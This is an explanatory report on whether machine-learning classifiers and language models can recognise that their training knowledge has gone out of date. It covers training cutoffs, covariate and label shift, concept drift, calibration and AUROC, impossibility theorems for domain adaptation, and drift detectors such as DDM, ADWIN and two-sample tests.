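# Can AI Systems Recognise When Their Training Knowledge Has Gone Out of Date?

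## What stale knowledge is and what recognising it would mean

Stale knowledge is knowledge that was correct when a machine-learning model acquired it but is wrong now. A model learns from data gathered up to some date, and the world keeps changing after that. For example, a language model may name a chief executive who has since resigned. A hospital's risk score may rely on a link between a blood test result and a bad outcome, even though a new treatment has since weakened that link.

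Whether a model can recognise that its answer is stale is a hard question, because the same words, produced just as fluently, were correct a year earlier. The question applies to classifiers, which assign a label or a probability to a record or an image, and to language models, which answer in text.

### Training, deployment and the gap between them

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits a set of examples. A classifier trains on past cases with recorded answers. Large language models are trained in two stages. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, describes pretraining on large, diverse datasets, from which the model acquires language, followed by post-training, which makes it an effective assistant. After training comes deployment, when people use the model on real questions or patients.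 During ordinary deployment, the parameters stay fixed regardless of what users type.

The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. It is a blurrier line than it sounds. People go on writing about an event for years, so the last months before a cutoff are thinly covered when the developer collects the text. Anthropic accordingly publishes both a "reliable knowledge" cutoff and a "training data" cutoff for some models, and the two can differ. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, the comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* has February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* has July 2025. (Declared cutoffs can also disagree with the ones that outside researchers measure.)

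Developers usually retrain models at intervals rather than continuously. Constant training is expensive, and training on new material can damage what the model learned earlier, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A developer who tests each model for safety before release would also have to repeat the tests on every altered version. Hospitals have their own reasons not to update a risk score constantly, since the true outcomes arrive late and clinicians want a score of 0.4 to mean the same thing this month as last month.

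Jozefiak (2026) points out in *How stale is your AI?* that web search does not bring a model up to date. The model retrieves a few pages, uses them in one answer, and starts the next conversation with the same parameters as before.

Every language model is somewhat out of date when it is released, because its training data ends at an earlier cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June 2026, a gap of four to five months. For its successor, Fable 5.1, Anthropic lists a June 2026 cutoff and a 1 September release, which narrowed the gap to two or three months. But a newer model doesn't always have newer knowledge. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, and Anthropic's *Models overview* still lists a June 2026 cutoff for Fable 5.2, so the gap widened again.

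OpenAI's gaps between cutoff and release are similar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff as 30 April 2026, and Jozefiak dates its release to 3 September, four months later. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory entry, gives a cutoff of 18 May 2026 for that model, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports its release on 17 November, six months later. Google has had longer gaps. Jozefiak's list puts Gemini 3.1 Pro's cutoff at January 2025 and its release at February 2026, thirteen months later. Google released its latest model, Gemini 4 Neon, in November 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*) without stating a cutoff, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon*. This is common, as developers had published cutoffs for only 10 of the 20 models that Jozefiak checked in September 2026.

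Models also stay in use after release, so their knowledge keeps ageing. Anthropic has committed to keeping Fable 5.1 available until at least September 2027, when its knowledge will be more than a year old. In September 2026, Anthropic's current small model was still Haiku 4.5, whose reliable knowledge ended nineteen months earlier.

### How the world moves away from the training data

Statisticians write X for the input and Y for the right answer. P(X) is how often each input occurs, P(Y) is how often each answer is the right one, and P(Y|X) is the probability of an answer given an input. Training data is a sample from the joint distribution P(X,Y), which is how often each pair of input and answer occurs. Temporal shift is any change in that distribution over time. The joint distribution equals both P(X) × P(Y|X) and P(Y) × P(X|Y), so researchers classify shifts by which factor has changed.

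A hospital risk score, for example, uses a patient's age, vital signs and blood tests (X) to estimate the chance that the patient will need intensive care within a day (Y).

In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. If the hospital opens a ward for the elderly, more of its patients are older, but an 80-year-old with given test results has the same risk as before. The score becomes unreliable only to the extent that its training data included too few such patients.

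In label shift, P(Y) changes while the inputs typical of each answer stay the same. Suppose a blood test is abnormal in 60% of patients who go on to need intensive care and in 10% of those who do not. In an ordinary season, 100 patients in 1,000 need intensive care. Of these, 60 have an abnormal test, as do 90 of the other 900, so the risk for a patient with an abnormal test is 60 in 150, or 40%. If a bad winter virus doubles the number who need intensive care to 200, then 120 of them have an abnormal test, as do 80 of the other 800, and the risk rises to 120 in 200, or 60%. A score that still outputs 40% is now too low, even though the test is abnormal in the same share of each group as before.

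In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes, which means that the right answer for the same input is different. For example, a new drug might halve the risk that an abnormal test result used to indicate. If the record does not show who received the drug, a patient from before its introduction and one from after it will have different risks even when their records are identical.

These definitions overlap. In the virus example, P(Y|X) also moved, from 40% to 60%, so strictly by the definition the winter counts as concept drift too. The practical difference is that anyone who learns the new overall rate can correct the score by arithmetic, whereas the effect of the drug has to be learned from new cases. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026), an empirical study of models under temporal shift, notes that the types rarely occur in isolation. One of its datasets contains 37,921 portraits of American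 high-school seniors taken between 1905 and 2013, from which a classifier predicts sex. Hairstyles and clothes changed over the century (covariate shift), and so did what a given hairstyle indicated about the sitter (concept drift).

The running example for a language model is the question "Who leads this company?" Under covariate shift, users start asking about different companies. Under label shift, one person's name becomes the right answer more often, perhaps because her company is in the news, but people who ask about her phrase their questions as before. Neither shift does much harm here, because each question keeps its answer. Concept drift matters because the right answer to the same question changes, as when the board replaces the chief executive.

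The question "Who leads this company?" reads the same before and after the answer changes, so a procedure that inspects only inputs cannot detect the change. Proofs about detectability make this limit precise. Adding today's date to the input partly helps. "Who leads this company, as of December 2026?" still has no answer in the training data, but it differs visibly from the questions that do.

### Stale answers, ignorance and invention

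When a model is asked who leads a company, its answer is stale if it names the person who held the post at the training cutoff but has since left. If the company was founded after the cutoff, the model is ignorant of it and should say so. If the model gives a plausible name that never belonged to any leader of that company, the answer is invented, which papers call confabulation or hallucination.

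Tests of factual accuracy often don't distinguish stale answers from invented ones. Anthropic, for instance, describes asking its models questions on 41 subjects without web access and marking each answer as right, wrong or declined. This is a sensible way to test whether a model admits ignorance, but it counts both stale and invented answers as "wrong", and the remedies for them probably differ. An invented answer tends to rest on little evidence, which a model might in principle detect. A stale answer may rest on thousands of consistent documents, and high confidence in it was justified when the model learned it. A method that detects invention by looking for uncertainty could therefore miss staleness altogether.

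Staleness also depends on the question. Only answers to questions about the present can go stale, because the answer to a question about a past date, such as "Who led the company in March 2025?", doesn't change.

### What it means to recognise staleness

In this report, a model "knows" something if its outputs vary in the right way with that thing. In this sense, recognising stale knowledge covers three abilities, and a model may have some of them without the others.

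The most basic form of recognition is knowing that time has passed since the training cutoff. A model might get this from a date in its instructions, or infer it from the fact that people use models for months or years after training ends. This alone doesn't show whether any particular fact is out of date.

A further ability is knowing that a particular answer may have changed. This requires knowing roughly how quickly different facts go out of date. Capital cities stay the same for centuries, chief executives for some years, and share prices for seconds. If one chief executive in eight leaves each year, the chance that a given one has left within eighteen months of the cutoff is 1 − (7/8)^1.5, or about 18%. A model could estimate this roughly from old data alone, but it could not tell which executives had left unless the data contained a hint, such as an announced retirement.

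A model can then act on its doubt by hedging ("as of early 2026 it was..."), abstaining, or looking the answer up. It can fail to do so even when it has the relevant knowledge, as when it states today's date correctly and then gives an old name without qualification. It can also hedge without recognising which answers are stale, for example by attaching a warning about its cutoff to every answer, including the capital of France.

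A classifier has fewer ways to show any of this. The hospital score outputs one number, so unless its designers added an option to abstain, it can show doubt only through a probability closer to the middle. A reader cannot distinguish that from an ordinary borderline patient's score.

Detection can also happen outside the model. A neural network computes a list of numbers, its hidden state, at each layer as it processes an input. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property such as "this fact has changed" from those numbers. If the probe works, the hidden state contains information that separates changed facts from unchanged ones, though the model may not use that information in its answer. A monitor is further removed from the model. It is a procedure that checks inputs, outputs or results for signs of change. One common design tracks the error rate, issues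 a warning when the rate crosses one threshold and declares drift when it crosses a higher one. Such a monitor can catch concept drift because it has access to the true outcomes, which the model never receives, but it has to wait for those outcomes to arrive. Because the detection comes from the monitor and its supply of fresh results, it is not evidence that the model recognised anything.

### Calibration, AUROC and false alarms

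Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 90 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. Suppose those answers name chief executives, who turn over at the rate assumed above. Eighteen months later, about 74 would still be correct. If the model still reports 90% confidence, it is overconfident by 16 percentage points.

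A simple fix is to report 74% confidence for every answer. This restores calibration on average but doesn't distinguish stale answers from current ones. Recognising that time has passed is enough to make this correction, but not to identify which answers are stale, and that ability needs a different measure.

That measure is usually AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a detector gives two stale answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three current answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of a stale and a current answer, the stale answer scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so lowering every confidence by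 the same 16 points doesn't change it.

The two measures can also diverge in the hospital example. During the winter virus, the score gave a risk of 40% when it should have given 60%, a serious calibration failure. Its AUROC for identifying patients who will need intensive care stays the same, because under label shift the patients who need it look the same as before, and so do those who don't. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would therefore miss the calibration failure.

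A detector's usefulness also depends on how common stale answers are, which AUROC does not reflect. Suppose a detector flags 80% of stale answers and wrongly flags 10% of current ones. If 50 of 1,000 answers are stale, it flags 40 stale answers and 95 current ones, so about seven in ten flags are false alarms. If 500 are stale, it flags 400 stale answers and 50 current ones, and only one flag in nine is false. A test set built to be half stale can therefore make a detector look far more reliable than it would be in use.

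Monitors that run continuously also produce false alarms because they repeat their tests so often. A hospital that checks 20 inputs every day, each with a test that has a 1% chance of a false alarm, should expect about 73 false alarms a year if nothing in the data has changed.

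## Theory: what a model can detect without seeing the new facts

Most of the theory of detection follows from the fact that the world can change without changing a detector's inputs. For example, the question "Who leads this company?" reads the same before and after a change of chief executive. In such cases the detector can only guess whether a change has happened, without an assumption about how the world changes or some trace of the change in the data.

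### The two-worlds argument

Two hypothetical worlds are identical up to a model's training cutoff. In both, Ana Ruiz leads a company, thousands of documents name her as its leader, and a developer trains the same model on the same text. Ruiz keeps the job in the first world, but in the second the board replaces her six months after the cutoff. A year after the cutoff, a user in each world asks the model who leads the company.

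1. The model's parameters are the same in both worlds, because the training data was the same and nobody has altered the model since.
2. The input is the same, word for word.
3. The model's answer, its stated confidence and its hidden states depend only on the parameters and the input, plus random draws if the model samples its words. The draws have the same probabilities in both worlds, so all these quantities do too.
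4. A detector that receives only these quantities therefore raises an alarm equally often in both.

If the detector flags the answer 30% of the time in the world where Ruiz has left, it also flags it 30% of the time in the world where she has stayed. Its hit rate equals its false alarm rate, so it does no better than guessing. A larger model would not help, because step 3 holds for any computation on the same input. Asking a second model to check the first would not help either if the second model's training data ends on the same date.

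Real changes often leave some trace in the questions people ask. When a company dismisses its chief executive, for example, people ask more questions about it and phrase them differently. The size of this trace limits how well a model can detect the change. It is measured by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

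Suppose a detector raises an alarm whenever its observation falls in some set A. Its hit rate is the probability of A in the changed world, and its false alarm rate is the probability of A in the unchanged one. The set A is one of the events over which the total variation distance takes its maximum, so

hit rate − false alarm rate ≤ total variation distance between what the detector observes in the two worlds.

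In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove the same inequality for a classifier that abstains on some inputs. They draw each new input by drawing an old one and then, with probability equal to the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, replacing it. The classifier can behave differently only on the replaced inputs, so its abstention rate can rise by at most that distance.

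In the hospital example, 15% of patients have an abnormal blood test in an ordinary season, and 20% do in the virus winter. For a detector that receives one patient's result, the distance is 0.05, so its hit rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most five percentage points. But a detector that receives 1,000 results at once, and raises an alarm if more than 175 are abnormal, does so for about 1% of ordinary batches and about 97% of batches from the virus winter.

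Pooling cases makes a small difference easier to detect, but it doesn't help when there is no difference. If the hospital's records don't show who received the new drug, even a million of them look the same as they would have without the drug. Pooling also requires access to many cases. A monitor has that access, but a language model usually handles each conversation separately, so the limit for a single observation still applies.

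### What the impossibility theorems add

Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem called domain adaptation. A learner receives old examples with answers and new examples without answers, and must predict the missing ones. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked which assumptions guarantee success. They considered three. The first, covariate shift, is that each input has the same correct answer in the old and new data. The second is that the old and new inputs have similar distributions. The third is that a single classifier available to the learner does well on both old and new data.

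Earlier work had established that similar inputs and a shared good classifier are together enough. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift combined with only one of these is not enough, whatever the algorithm or the amount of data.

Their construction for similar inputs uses closely and evenly spaced points on a line. The old data occupies the odd-numbered points, where the answer is always 0, and the new data occupies the even-numbered points. Any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of old points as of new ones, so a classifier that divides the line at a threshold can hardly tell the two sets apart. Covariate shift also holds, but only because no point belongs to both sets. In one possible world, the answer at every new point is 0, and in another it is 1. The learner receives identical data in both worlds, so the error rates of any classifier it produces on the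 new points add up to 100% across the two worlds. Therefore, for any learner, there is at least one world in which its error rate is 50% or more with probability at least one half.

This theorem is about learning rather than raising alarms, but its proof uses the same two-worlds argument. The theorem is also stronger in one respect, because the learner fails even though no old answer has changed. It fails on new questions that only resemble old ones.

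The positive result offers less comfort than it might seem to. Whether one classifier does well on both old and new data depends on the new answers, so nobody can check it from the new inputs alone. In the example with points on a line, it is true in one world and false in the other. A bound that Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, presents makes the same division. With high probability, a classifier trained on old data has an error on new data that exceeds the best achievable by at most

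- a term that shrinks as the old data grows,
- twice the average change in the right answers, and
- twice the total variation distance between old and new inputs.

Unlabelled new inputs can in principle reveal the distance. They reveal nothing about the change in the answers.

Letting the learner abstain helps, as long as the correct answers don't change. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which may miss the abnormalities that COVID-19 causes. Their learner receives old scans with diagnoses and new scans without them, and it can decline to classify any scan. The new scans can come from any distribution, and an adversary may even choose them. The theory requires that the correct answer for each input stays the same and that some classifier in a known class gives it. The class must also have a limited VC dimension, which is the largest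 number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way.

The algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier on the old data. It then searches the class for a rival that agrees with this classifier on the old data but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. Wherever the two disagree, the old data can't settle who is right, so the algorithm abstains. It repeats the search until no such rival is left. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner wrongly answers at most a share 2ε of new inputs and abstains on at most a share ε of inputs like the old ones, where

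ε = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n,

d is the VC dimension, and n is the number of old examples and also of new ones. With d = 10, a million examples of each kind and 99% certainty, ε is about 0.034. The learner then answers fewer than 7% of the new inputs wrongly and abstains needlessly on fewer than 3.5% of ordinary ones. Nothing limits its abstentions on new inputs in absolute terms, and if every new scan looks unfamiliar it may decline them all.

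Goldwasser and colleagues say that their method doesn't address changed answers. One of their examples is a detector of illegal images. If the law changed, new images would still look like old ones, and Rejectron would find no rival classifier that fits the old data but disagrees about the new. It would abstain on almost no images and misclassify every image whose legal status had changed.

A learner might instead refuse a whole batch of new data. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) defines such a learner by two conditions, each of which must hold with high probability. If the learner accepts the batch, its classifier has low error on the new data (soundness). If the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, the learner accepts the batch (completeness). Completeness rules out a learner that satisfies soundness by refusing every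 batch.

Klivans and colleagues assume that the old inputs follow a known and convenient distribution, such as a multidimensional bell curve, and assume nothing about the new inputs. Their main test compares the averages of the input features, and of their squares and products, in the old and new data, and rejects the batch if these differ too much. They prove that tests of this kind work efficiently for simple classifiers, such as those that divide the space with a flat boundary. For some richer classes of classifier, any such learner needs at least 2^(0.04d) examples from either the old data or the new, where d now stands for the number of features and is large. With 1,000 features, this is about a trillion examples.

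If one classifier in the class gets both the old and the new answers right, acceptance means low error. Otherwise the guarantee weakens as λ grows, where λ is the smallest sum of old and new error that any single classifier in the class achieves. Klivans and colleagues prove that this weakening is unavoidable. They keep the inputs fixed and compare a world where every answer stays the same (λ = 0) with one where every answer flips (λ = 1). Because the inputs haven't changed, the learner must accept in both worlds to satisfy completeness. A classifier with 2% error in the first world has 98% error in the second.

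They call this case contrived because the old data holds no useful information about the new answers. That seems fair for most classification tasks, since the answers for a whole population rarely flip at once. The case is less unusual for individual facts. Text from before the cutoff usually contains little information about who will replace a chief executive, and the replacement makes a previously correct answer wrong.

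### Shifts that show in the inputs

When the inputs change, a detector can find the difference between old and new data. If a hospital opens a ward for the elderly, for example, comparing old and new records will show that the average age of patients has risen. But this comparison doesn't show whether the model's answers are now wrong. Under pure covariate shift, where the inputs change but their relationship to the outcome does not, a well-trained model may remain accurate, and detecting the shift is then of little use. Experiments on later data are needed to measure how often such tests distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones.

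Unlabelled new inputs can also guide learning. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. They also describe settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled new inputs, which are often much cheaper to collect.

Under label shift, a model's own outputs can be used to estimate the size of the change as well as to detect it. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier that a clinic trains when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it predicts pneumonia in 5% of patients. Since the classifier is the same, the increase must come from a change in the patients. The true rate may be higher than 5%, because a classifier trained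 when the disease was rare will tend to underestimate its probability in doubtful cases.

The method assumes that the change is a label shift, that every class occurred in the training data, and that the classifier's outputs differ enough between classes to tell the classes apart. The classifier does not have to be accurate or calibrated.

The arithmetic is easy to follow for the hospital, treating the blood test as a classifier with two outputs. It flags 60% of the patients who will need intensive care and 10% of those who won't. These two rates come from the training data and, under label shift, still hold. This winter the test flags 20% of all patients. If q is the unknown share who will need intensive care, then

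0.6q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.20,

so 0.5q = 0.10 and q = 20%, double the old rate of 10%. The hospital has learned this without waiting for a single outcome. It can now correct its score for an abnormal test from 40% to the 60% worked out earlier, and for a normal test from about 5% to 0.4 × 0.20 / 0.80 = 10%. With more classes the single equation becomes a system of equations, one for each possible output.

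The estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points with 1,000 patients. That error grows as the test gets worse at distinguishing the two groups. If the test flagged 60% of both groups, q would drop out of the equation, and the outputs would contain no information about it.

This estimate depends on the assumption of label shift. Suppose the virus never came, and a faulty batch of test kits began flagging 15.6% of healthy patients instead of 10%. The hospital would again find 20% of patients flagged (0.6 × 0.10 + 0.156 × 0.90), and the same equation would again give q = 20%, although the true rate was still 10%. The detector would correctly signal a change but misidentify what had changed. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that the task is impossible without assumptions about how the data changes.

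### Fresh answers and evidence in the prompt

The theorems all concern detectors that never receive new answers, and even a modest number of new answers can make a change detectable. In the earlier drug example, the new drug cuts the risk that a patient with an abnormal test will need intensive care from 40% to 20%. A hospital that follows up 100 such patients expects about 40 to need intensive care if nothing has changed, and about 20 if the drug has had its effect. An alarm that goes off at 30 or fewer catches the change more than 99% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 2.5%. However, the hospital has to wait for the outcomes and record them.

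A language model's prompt can contain evidence of a change. A user may write "now that Ruiz has gone", or a search tool may add a news article. The inputs then differ between the two worlds, so step 2 of the argument fails. How much this helps depends on how often such evidence appears and how often it is false. If 30% of users mention the departure in the world where it happened, and 1% repeat a false rumour of it in the world where it didn't, a model that relies on these remarks can have a hit rate at most 29 percentage points above its false alarm rate.

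Today's date is weaker evidence. It is December 2026 in both worlds, so the date can't show which one the model is in. But the model can use the date to work out how much time has passed, which is useful if it can also roughly estimate how fast such facts change.

### Estimating staleness from elapsed time

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) defines the staleness of a fact as the probability that it is outdated when someone asks about it, given that it was true at the cutoff. This probability rises with the time since the cutoff, and it has a simple formula if facts of a given kind change at a constant average rate.

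Let the rate be r changes a year, and divide a period of t years into n short intervals. The chance of a change in any one interval is about rt/n, so the chance that the fact survives all of them is about (1 − rt/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−rt). The chance that the fact has changed at least once is therefore

s = 1 − exp(−rt).

At 0.25 changes a year, 39% of facts have changed after two years and 63% after four. The four-year figure is below 100%, even though facts change once every four years on average, because some change twice in that time and others not at all. For the chief executives mentioned earlier, the rate is about 0.13 changes a year. Mohsin and colleagues write that in fast-moving fields, more than half of time-dependent facts can go out of date within months. If half are stale after six months, the rate is about 1.4 changes a year.

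A model might answer 95% of such questions correctly at its cutoff, with a well-calibrated confidence of 95%. After two years its accuracy would be 0.95 × 0.61, or about 58%, if we ignore the few wrong answers that later become right. Its confidence may still be 95%, because neither the parameters nor the questions have changed.

| Years since cutoff | Facts changed | Accuracy | Confidence if uncorrected |
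|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 39% | 58% | 95% |
| 4 | 63% | 35% | 95% |

A model that has the date and a good estimate of the rate could multiply its confidence by exp(−rt) and report 58%. A model without the date could still adjust its confidence for average use. If people are equally likely to use it at any time in the two years after its cutoff, about 79% of the facts are still true on average, so a confidence of 75% would be right over the period as a whole.

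The rate can be estimated from old data. Suppose the training text records who led 200 companies over five years, or 1,000 company-years, and mentions 250 changes. The estimated rate is then 0.25 a year, with a standard error of about 0.016 if the changes are independent. Mohsin and colleagues assert that language models cannot reliably distinguish timeless facts from time-dependent ones. The mathematics does not imply this, since text from before the cutoff shows how often companies change their leaders. Whether a given model uses that information is an empirical question.

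Classifiers can also learn a pattern of change from past data. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and colleagues, 2025) uses a series of dated, labelled batches to estimate how much weight each should get when training a model for the next period. The method weights all past cases equally when sampling noise matters more than change over time. When change matters more, it can favour the latest batch or reduce the weights exponentially with age. The theory assumes that the relation between two periods depends only on the time between them, so change continues at its past pace. A sudden break, such as a pandemic, would violate that assumption.

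The constant-rate formula has the same weakness and two others. First, many facts don't change at a constant rate. A president with a fixed four-year term is unlikely to leave in the first year and quite likely to leave at the end of the fourth. Second, using an average rate for different kinds of fact can mislead. If half of a set of facts never change and the other half change 0.5 times a year, the average rate is 0.25, but only 32% are stale after two years and 43% after four, instead of the 39% and 63% the formula predicts. A model would do better with a separate rate for each kind of fact.

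A frozen model can estimate the risk that an answer is stale, but it cannot observe the change that makes it stale. A good score on a test of staleness detection may reflect only the ability to estimate risk. Suppose a test has 100 questions about chief executives, 39 of them with stale answers, and 100 about capital cities, none of them stale. A detector that gives every chief executive question the same high score and every capital city question the same low score has an AUROC of 0.81, counting ties as half. On the chief executive questions alone, its AUROC is 0.5, equivalent to chance, because it gives stale and current answers the same score.

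*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained to predict from a model's hidden states whether an answer had changed since the cutoff. A probe can succeed at this without contradicting the two-worlds argument, because it compares different questions in one world, and some kinds of fact change more often than others. Even a probe that succeeds among chief executives alone might be using clues in the old text, such as a leader's age.

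## Experiments on classifiers tested with later data

Theory limits what a detector can do, but experiments are needed to find out how fast real classifiers lose accuracy and how often real changes show up in the inputs. Researchers take a dataset with dates, train a classifier on the earlier years and test it on the later ones. Because the correct answers for the later years are already known, they can calculate how far accuracy fell in each period. They can also run a drift detector on the later data and check whether its alarms coincide with the falls, hiding the answers if the method is meant to work without them. Several of the main benchmarks measure only the fall in accuracy.

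### How far accuracy falls

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, assembled five timestamped datasets with six prediction tasks. For each task, they trained a classifier on data from the years before a fixed date, then compared its score on cases from those years that were not used in training with its score on later cases.

| Task | Period of the data | Score, training years | Score, later years |
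|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, from a school portrait | 1930–2013 | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use, from a satellite image | 2002–2017 | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2019 | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital (AUROC) | 2008–2019 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| News category, from a headline | 2012–2018 | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Subject of a scientific preprint, from its title | 2007–2022 | 53.8% | 45.9% |

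The abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the six drops in the table average 11.5 points if we count AUROC in hundredths. Yao and colleagues included only datasets on which performance dropped substantially, so neither figure estimates the drop for a typical classifier.

The decline wasn't steady either. Portrait classifiers trained on pre-1970 photographs did better on photographs from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, so a model's age is only a rough guide to its error. Yao and colleagues also tried 12 alternatives to ordinary training, and none was consistently better. For example, averaging a network's parameters during training raised later accuracy on portraits from 79.5% to 84.3% but lowered it on readmissions from 61.3% to 59.1%.

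Holzinger and Colletti tested whether some kinds of model lose less accuracy on later data than others. They trained each of 21 image classifiers on the school portraits several times, with a different cutoff year each time, and tested every version on every period. The best convolutional networks, which build their features from small regions of an image, scored about 93% on their own period and almost 14 percentage points lower on later ones. The smallest multilayer perceptron, a plain network with no built-in assumptions about images, scored 69% on its own period and 7 points lower on later ones. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that make a model accurate in its own period are the first to go out of date.

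The portrait results support this less strongly than the raw drops in accuracy suggest. Guessing scores 50%, so the perceptron started only 19 points above chance and lost 37% of that margin, while the convolutional network started 43 points above chance and lost 32%. The convolutional network was also still more accurate on the later portraits, at 79% against 62%. The Amazon reviews provide better evidence. Recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, predicted star ratings best in their own period, but their squared error later rose by up to 0.128, compared with at most 0.089 for networks that ignore word order. In sorting preprints into seven subjects, all the model families trained on the data had similar scores and similar declines.

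Large pretrained image models lost 8 to 10 points on the portraits, less than the convolutional networks did. However, their developers had trained them on large collections of modern images before Holzinger and Colletti fitted a final layer to the old portraits, so the 1950 cutoff applied only to that layer. Some of the models' apparent robustness may come from the earlier training.

Accuracy can also fall because the later cases are harder, rather than because the model is out of date. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate these causes by dividing the old model's accuracy on a later period by the accuracy of a model trained on that period. Around 1970, one portrait classifier's accuracy fell from 99% on its own period to 77% on later years, but this ratio stayed near 90%. Models trained on the later years must therefore have reached only about 86%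 on the same portraits, so more than half of the 22-point fall came from harder data, and retraining would not have recovered that part.

Comparing an old model with a fresh one understates how outdated the old model is if the fresh model is weak. Iovine and colleagues trained each of their standard models on a single year of data, and on satellite images these models reached only 32% accuracy when tested on the same year. Yao and colleagues trained a model on fourteen years of satellite images, and it reached 54% accuracy on later ones.

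Iovine and colleagues also estimate how many years pass before the change in accuracy becomes statistically evident. They report about six years for most models on the satellite images, but this figure mostly reflects the length of their observation window. They looked only six years ahead and recorded a 7 whenever the change had not become statistically evident by then, which happened for eight of the ten starting years with one model.

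### Detectors that use outcomes

All these measurements use the later answers, as do the most direct detectors. In 2004, Gama and colleagues introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM), a two-threshold monitor of the kind described earlier. It works in three steps.

1. After i cases, it computes the error rate so far, p, and its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/i).
2. It stores the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min.
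3. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, and declares drift at p_min + 3s_min.

If a hospital's risk score misclassifies 10% of its first 1,000 patients, s_min is about 0.95 percentage points, and DDM declares drift when p + s reaches 12.8%. If the error rate for new patients then doubles to 20%, DDM declares drift after about 240 more patients. If the same change came after 10,000 patients with a 10% error rate, it would take about 640 more, because DDM averages the new errors with a larger number of earlier results.

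ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, avoids this dilution by discarding old results. It keeps a window of recent ones and tries different ways of cutting the window into an older part and a newer part. If the error rates in the two parts differ by more than a limit, it reports a change and drops the older part. In the basic version, the limit is

√(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

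where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of results in the two parts, n is their total, and δ controls the risk of a false alarm. With 1,000 results in each part and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 12 percentage points. A refinement that takes account of how much the results vary lowers it to about 10.

Like any monitor that waits for outcomes, DDM and ADWIN can detect pure concept drift. Harmless changes trigger them only by chance, but both can miss a shift that harms a small group of patients while barely changing the average. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) describes performance-based detection as generally more reliable, but uses only methods that analyse the data directly because of the limitations of performance-based detection for malware.

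### Detectors that work without outcomes

A two-sample test checks whether a batch of old data and a batch of new data could plausibly come from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared many such tests in *Failing Loudly* (2019), using artificially altered images. The test that did best overall examined the classifier's outputs instead of the images. It runs both batches through the classifier and collects the probabilities given to each class. For each class, it then computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new probabilities. It raises an alarm if the gap for any class is too large to be due to chance.

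The limit has to allow for the number of tests. With ten classes and an overall false-alarm risk of 5%, the risk for each class's test is 0.5%. The alarm then goes off at a gap of about 0.077 for batches of 1,000 cases and about 0.0077 for batches of 100,000, so with enough data a two-sample test will detect shifts far too small to matter. The test will also miss pure concept drift, as the two-worlds argument explains, and a test on outputs misses changes in the inputs that don't change the distribution of outputs.

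Another approach directly estimates a classifier's accuracy on new data. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), Garg and colleagues proposed a method called average thresholded confidence. It uses old cases with known answers to set a confidence threshold so that the share of cases below it equals the classifier's error rate. If the classifier got 100 of 1,000 old cases wrong, the threshold is set so that 100 of the 1,000 fall below it. The share of new cases below the same threshold is the estimated error rate. If 250 of 1,000 new cases fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 75%, and an operator who requires 85% would treat this as an alarm.

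This output is more useful than only reporting a change, because it estimates the harm to accuracy. But the estimate is only right if low confidence is linked to error in the same way as before. If the right answers change but the inputs don't, the estimate stays at 90% whatever the true accuracy.

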